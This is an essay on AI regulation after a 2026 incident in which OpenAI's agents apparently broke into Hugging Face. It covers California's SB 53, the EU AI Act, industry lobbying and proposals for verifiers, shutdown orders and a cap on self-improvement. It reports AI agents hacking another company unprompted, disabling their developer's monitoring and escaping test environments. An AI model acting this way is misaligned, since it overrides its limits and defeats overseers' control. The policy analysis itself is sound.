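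The complaint against OpenAI lists eight state lawyers besides Bonta. If each cost the state $250,000 a year and worked on nothing else, a year of the case would cost $2 million, twice the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. An attorney general who cares about public safety may accept that cost, but it is hard to justify for a late document or a vague framework. The state is therefore likely to leave minor breaches unpunished, though a letter may be enough to correct some of them.

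Other authorities can help where SB 53 falls short. Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the hack, according to Detrow and Myrow. The Iowa Attorney General's Office says an Iowa-led coalition considers OpenAI's failure to ensure the safety of its products an imminent risk to its members' states. Iowa has no frontier AI law like California's, but states can use their general consumer laws. The Federal Trade Commission has also opened an industry-wide investigation, though such investigations can take years.

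A federal law also prohibits computer hacking, but it fits this case poorly because prosecutors normally have to prove that somebody intended the unauthorised access, and OpenAI says no human directed its agents. Civil suits over careless testing are therefore the more promising route.

### The EU's first four months of fining power

The EU's rules would probably have covered the hack better than California's. Under the Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, an attack by a developer's agents on another company could well count as a reportable cybersecurity breach even if nobody was hurt. Reports of such breaches are not normally public, so we don't know whether OpenAI sent one to the AI Office.

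Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer, but it can also ask for documents, test a general-purpose model itself, and require the provider to reduce the model's risks or withdraw it from the European market. Unlike Bonta, the Commission doesn't have to persuade a judge first, although the provider can challenge its decisions in court.

But the hack happened in July, before the Commission gained the power to impose fines on 2 August. OpenAI's duties were already in force, so the Commission could investigate. If it tried to fine OpenAI for conduct before that date, the company would object that no fine had been available at the time. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found that the same security failures had continued into August.

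There is no public record of a fine or formal proceeding against a developer of a general-purpose model in the first four months. This is weak evidence that the Commission is reluctant to enforce the rules. The Commission opened a case against the social network X under another digital law, the Digital Services Act, in December 2023 and took two years to impose a fine. It may also have sent model developers private requests for information. If there were still no formal case in 2028, that would be stronger evidence of reluctance, especially if a serious incident had happened in the meantime.

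The AI Office may still have too few specialists. The Digital Omnibus added to its work, and the people who can test a frontier model could earn much more at a developer. The number of fines would be a weaker early sign of enforcement than whether the Office runs its own tests or relies on what developers send it.

### How far opponents are responsible

Opponents helped create the gap in SB 53. To meet their concerns, legislators amended the bill so that some incidents had to be reported only if they caused actual harm. This is the clearest way opposition has weakened enforcement so far. Legislators made the change almost a year before the hack, when few people outside the industry were paying attention to the definition of an incident. The official who later applied that definition may have had no wish to protect OpenAI.

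Pressure on the enforcer might lead an attorney general to drop a strong case after a company threatened to leave the state, or legislators to cut the budget of the office that brought the case. There is no public evidence of either in California, where Bonta sued OpenAI even though the state benefits financially from the AI industry. AI-related companies there attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the money helped turn a state deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

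The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint is harder to classify because Bonta's office did not explain its decision not to sue. The framework's ambiguous wording would have been an obstacle for any prosecutor, and the law was only weeks old. The office may also have been short of technical staff, agreed with OpenAI, never examined the claim closely, or acted out of political caution.

The number and unity of a rule's opponents probably matter less once an official has sued a particular company. Companies lobbying for a weaker law can free ride on each other's efforts, but a defendant can't rely on others to fight its case. If a state sued OpenAI, for example, OpenAI would bear most of the cost of losing, so it would have a strong reason to pay for its own defence, and it could easily afford more lawyers than the state had assigned to the case. Its competitors might worry about the precedent, but some could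 gain customers if a court found OpenAI's testing unsafe.

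## How the 2026 incidents split the opposition and led to stricter proposals

The Hugging Face hack changed what some developers asked legislators for, months before California sued over it. A visible failure can weaken opposition to a rule even if nobody changes their mind about the rule's merits. Voters pay more attention, so politicians take a bigger risk by siding with the industry, and a company that keeps fighting the rule may look like it's hiding something.

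A failure can also change which rule a company supports. Suppose a developer is content with the present law, which has a strictness of 2 out of 10, and opposes a bill that would raise it to 5. After a serious incident, the developer now expects legislators to raise the strictness to 8 unless somebody offers a milder alternative, so it supports the bill, even though it would still prefer the present law.

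Political scientists call a failure of this kind a focusing event. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland defined focusing events as sudden, fairly rare, harmful events that the public and officials learn about at nearly the same time. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 is a standard example. Congress had argued about oil spill liability for more than a decade and passed the Oil Pollution Act the year after the spill.

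Birkland also found that disasters do more to change policy when experts have already organised around the problem. A community of engineers and scientists had proposals ready for earthquakes, but there was no comparable group for hurricanes. California resembled the earthquake case because Senator Scott Wiener and the safety groups had been drafting frontier AI bills since 2024. The hack did little damage compared with an oil spill, so much of its influence probably came from fear of what the next one might do.

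### What the developers asked for after July

On 21 August, a month after announcing the hack, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would also have to monitor these models for serious incidents, which would fill a gap in the law. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as the first major laboratory to call for changes to SB 53.

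But OpenAI wanted a narrow definition of an incident, which according to Constantin would cover only behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its private information. The table applies that definition, the current law and the recommendations California published in November to three incidents in which nobody is hurt.

| Incident | SB 53 | OpenAI's definition | November recommendations |
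|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break into another company and gain access to its private files | Probably not reportable | Reportable | Reportable |
| Agents disable their own developer's monitoring | Reportable only if they use deception that materially raises catastrophic risk | Probably not reportable | Probably reportable |
| An agent reaches the internet without permission but breaks into nothing | Probably not reportable | Probably not reportable | Depends on how legislators define loss of control |

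OpenAI's definition closely fits the July hack but would probably not have covered the problem the company disclosed in October, that its internal agents could disable monitoring. OpenAI had also asked for stronger security throughout development to stop models from getting around internal controls. It was apparently more willing to accept a duty to prevent such behaviour than a duty to report it.

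There is a reasonable argument for a narrow definition. OpenAI counted more than 80 losses of control during testing, and if every developer had to report each minor escape, state officials might miss the serious ones. Officials could avoid this by asking for a short monthly list of minor cases and full reports on serious ones.

OpenAI went further on 9 September and called for binding national rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Three days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He proposed outside evaluators working inside the laboratories, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to bringing in such evaluators without waiting for a law, and CalMatters reports that OpenAI said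 it would do the same.

Other companies resisted. Mark Zuckerberg suggested an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Nvidia's Jensen Huang also remained opposed.

This division predated the hack. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 in 2025, and OpenAI had testified for Illinois's audit requirement in May 2026, two months before the hack. OpenAI's approach changed after July, when it asked a state to make an existing law stricter. In 2025, it had asked California to accept compliance with other arrangements instead.

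The developers also kept supporting weaker options. In late September, while Governor Newsom was deciding which state bills to sign, AI executives met President Trump and endorsed a federal approach based on self-regulation, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. OpenAI signed the resulting voluntary accord 20 days after it called for mandatory rules. A company can support binding rules and still accept a voluntary agreement while Congress does nothing, but OpenAI's call for binding rules had not required it to give anything up so far.

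### Newsom's change of course

In 2025, technology companies threatened to leave California if it regulated AI too strictly. The Los Angeles Times' *California backs down on AI laws so more tech leaders don’t flee* (2025) reports that activists thought the threats had worked. Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a bill to restrict children's access to companion chatbots, after the trade association TechNet and others campaigned against it.

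By September 2026 Newsom was much more willing to act. That month he signed a different chatbot law, which requires independent child-safety audits. The hack was not the only reason, because child-safety groups had kept up their own campaign. On frontier models, however, Newsom himself linked his actions to the hack. "After that Hugging Face incident weeks ago, we were on this," he told *Politico*, in an interview carried by California Political Review's *Newsom floats prospect of special session or executive action on AI* (2026). He said he had been talking to legislative leaders, safety advocates and representatives of the laboratories, and he raised the possibility of a special legislative session.

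On 18 September he instead ordered the Government Operations Agency to report by 16 November on possible changes to state law. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) lists four:

- independent verifiers working on site at every large developer;
- independent checks of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers already file;
- a "kill switch" for frontier models, which a verifier would test regularly;
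- a definition of a critical incident that includes loss of control.

The first item closely resembles what Amodei had proposed six days earlier. Once two of the largest developers promised to admit outside evaluators, it became much harder to argue that such a requirement was impossible to meet.

### The November recommendations

The agency's 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, went well beyond those four questions. Newsom presented it in Washington on 18 November as a template for federal law. The public was already anxious about failures at airlines, banks and government agencies, which federal officials said were separate technical faults rather than a coordinated attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). The plan may therefore have gained attention from events unrelated to rogue AI.

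California would set minimum safety standards for training, development and deployment. It would license verifiers to turn those standards into tests and assess models continuously. The verifiers would send regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Illinois's audit law, by contrast, lets developers redact the auditor's report before the Attorney General sees it.

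Developers would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. The limit for an imminent catastrophic risk would be 24 hours, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. The California State Assembly recorded a 24-hour rule for imminent threats in its analysis of SB 53, so the 24-hour limit is less of a change than it appears. The wider definition of an incident matters more, because events outside the definition have no reporting deadline.

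Under the proposed shutdown power, a developer would prepare a containment plan with its cloud providers for stopping training, disabling agents and restricting access. If a model got out of control, the developer would have to act first. State officials could order a shutdown only if the developer failed or refused to act, and only with compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control.

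The order would take effect at once, although the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the danger, lift the order when the danger had passed, and investigate afterwards. Al Bayan reports that the experts acknowledged this power would be of limited use against a model already running on servers outside the developer's control. This is a particular problem for models with downloadable weights, because nobody can recall every copy.

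One recommendation concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. Developers would disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research, and the state could cap the practice. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI praised the report but had not expected it to include such a limit, according to the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026).

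A cap would be hard to write. If an AI system proposed, coded and ran 1,000 experiments and an employee approved them all in ten minutes, a company could still say a human was involved. Legislators would need a measure that token approvals couldn't satisfy, such as the share of research computing that runs without substantive human review, and companies would then dispute what counts as substantive.

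### What returned from SB 1047

Several of these ideas had been in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session* records that the bill would have required a yearly outside audit from January 2026 and given the Attorney General the unredacted report on request.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | November recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut its model down | No requirement | Developer must demonstrate this ability, and the state can order a shutdown |
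| Outside checks | Yearly audit | No requirement | Continuous checks by licensed verifiers |
| Who decides what is safe enough | Duties in the statute, with a state board for auditing standards | Each developer, in its own framework | The state, through minimum standards |
| AI that designs its successors | No limit | No limit | State can impose a cap |

The agency also wants to reverse some of the cuts that legislators made to SB 53 in September 2025. Whistleblower protection would cover contractors again, and former employees too, according to CalMatters. The audit would return in a stronger form. A company that spent heavily on AI research would also count as a large frontier developer, whatever its revenue. For example, a company with $200 million in annual revenue that spent $5 billion a year on research would have heavier duties that don't currently apply to it.

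The governor's main recommendations don't include SB 1047's ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, or its fines linked to the cost of training. Minimum standards set by the state could have an effect similar to the ban, but only if the law forbids developers to release models that fail them. If the maximum fine stayed at $1 million per violation, a large developer might still save money by breaking a costly standard.

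### Who supports the plan and where it stands

Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, said he was encouraged that the report had advanced discussion of issues like independent evaluation. But his statement, as CalMatters reports it, did not commit the company to shutdown orders or a cap on self-improvement. Cuéllar had helped lead Newsom's earlier expert group, so Anthropic almost certainly understood what the state was proposing.

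The governor's office collected praise for the plan from safety groups, auditors and advocates who had reason to like it, but even they expected disputes. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes independent verification, predicted disagreements over logistics, timing, costs and how to divide power between states and the federal government.

Trade associations have less reason to attack a set of recommendations than a bill, because they can wait to see which parts legislators adopt. Their earlier conduct suggests they will oppose at least some of the recommendations. In September 2026, the California Chamber of Commerce was still leading the opposition to SB 947, a bill on automated decisions at work. It complained of broad definitions and compliance problems, but Newsom signed the bill.

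None of the November plan is law. Legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December, but Newsom leaves office in January, so Governor-elect Xavier Becerra will probably decide which ones to sign. Becerra has promised to move quickly on standards, verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority. On the *Artificial Intelligence* page of his campaign website, Xavier Becerra 2026, he promised a process that includes industry input "but is not captured by it".

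The change of governor removes Newsom, the veto player who stopped SB 1047, although he now supports much of what he once rejected. The positions of the two chambers are less certain because Wiener has left for Congress and business groups spent heavily to elect several of the new members.

AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of frontier AI, asked Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers because the technology was "not waiting on the legislative calendar". An ordinary California law passed in the 2027 session would take effect on 1 January 2028, while a law from a special session takes effect 91 days after the session ends. Legislators can also make a law effective immediately, but only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Opponents who can't defeat a bill could still delay it for months by denying it that majority.

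### Support for a principle and lobbying over details

Companies that endorse a safety principle often try to narrow the rule that would apply it. OpenAI asked for a wider law with a narrow definition of an incident. It also supported SB 813, a bill on verification organisations, after legislators removed the state-written standards. Anthropic asked for amendments that weakened SB 1047 before giving the bill cautious support. The federal bill Anthropic drafted in October 2026 would override some of California's laws.

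The endorsements may still be sincere. A developer has good reason to care about the definitions in a law it will have to obey for years, and some of its objections will be right. Legislators can learn more from an endorsement if the company accepts duties that would have exposed its own undisclosed problems.

The choice of verifiers will be a good test. CalMatters reported that the agency suggested legislators consider letting the state assign verifiers to developers, but Bullock notes that the agency left open who selects and pays them. Rif Saurous of the evaluation nonprofit METR told a state Senate hearing in October that evaluators feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with laboratories.

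If a verifier has five equally large clients and loses one after a harsh report, it loses a fifth of its income. The pressure to soften reports would be much weaker if the state assigned verifiers and paid them from a common fund. Even if developers seemed divided about regulation in general, they could all support independent verification in public while asking to choose their own verifiers, which is the detail that matters most.

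### Will the change last?

In a 1972 article, Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle", in which the public becomes alarmed about a problem, learns how much a solution would cost and gradually loses interest. Support for AI rules is broad for now. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin writes that four in five Americans want safety rules even if they slow development. But he thinks AI was only about the fourth or fifth most important cause of the backlash in the November elections. Voters may support a rule and still not notice when legislators weaken it.

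In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Eric Patashnik studied major American reforms after Congress passed them and found that they last when they break up the old arrangements and lead companies to make investments that depend on the new ones. After Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, it abolished the board that had set fares. Airlines rebuilt their networks around hubs, and new low-cost carriers appeared, so the industry no longer had a shared interest in restoring the old regulations.

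The 1986 tax reform, which removed many tax breaks in exchange for lower rates, did not last as well. Few companies had invested in anything that depended on the tax code staying simple, and later Congresses could restore the breaks one at a time.

The same reasoning applies to compliance costs. Suppose a rule requires a developer to build secure facilities for outside verifiers, at a cost of $30 million plus $5 million a year to run them. Repealing the rule before construction would save the developer $35 million in the first year. Repealing it afterwards would save only $5 million a year and would spare new competitors the $30 million the developer has already spent. The developer might still want a weaker rule, but it has much less reason to pay for a campaign against the existing one.

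If Patashnik is right, verification is the part of California's plan most likely to last. It would create licensed firms whose income depends on it, and the agency proposed a surcharge on their fees to fund CalCompute, a public computing service whose users would then want the system to continue. These groups would be more reliable in defending verification than in keeping it strict, since a verifier can earn its fee from an easy test. A cap on self-improvement is the least likely to last, because it creates no industry that benefits from it and would restrict what may be the developers' most valuable work.

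The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, shows how the details of a reform can weaken after attention fades. The Act left almost 400 rules for regulators to write, by the law firm Davis Polk's count, and by July 2013 they had missed about 60% of the deadlines that had passed. In 2014, Congress used a large spending bill to repeal most of a rule on banks' derivatives trading. *The New York Times* had reported that Citigroup's recommendations accounted for more than 70 of the 85 lines in an earlier version of the repeal.

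The largest rollback came in 2018, when Congress raised the asset threshold at which a bank automatically faced the stricter federal regime from $50 billion to $250 billion. Sixteen Senate Democrats voted for the law. Its supporters presented it largely as relief for community and regional banks, which had employees and customers in every state. Silicon Valley Bank, whose chief executive had asked Congress for a higher threshold, failed in March 2023 with about $200 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the lighter regime had made supervision less effective.

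But Dodd-Frank was not repealed. The House passed a much broader rollback in 2017, and the Senate never voted on it. Large banks had already paid for much of their compliance by then, as Patashnik would expect, and a full repeal could not easily have won 60 Senate votes anyway.

Frontier developers have no allies like the community banks, at least while the heavier duties apply only to a handful of very large companies. They could gain such allies if a state extended its rules to businesses that merely use frontier models. More incidents could also keep the public's attention on AI for longer than it stayed on banking. The Governor of California cited dozens of recent cases of models escaping from test environments, and the Carnegie Endowment expects such incidents to become more frequent and serious as models improve.

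California's November plan is still more vulnerable to this kind of weakening than SB 53 was, because it leaves more for officials to write. If Becerra signed an ordinary bill in autumn 2027, the agency might spend 2028 drafting standards, and the verifiers might spend part of 2029 turning them into tests. Developers would be negotiating the most important technical details about three years after the hack.
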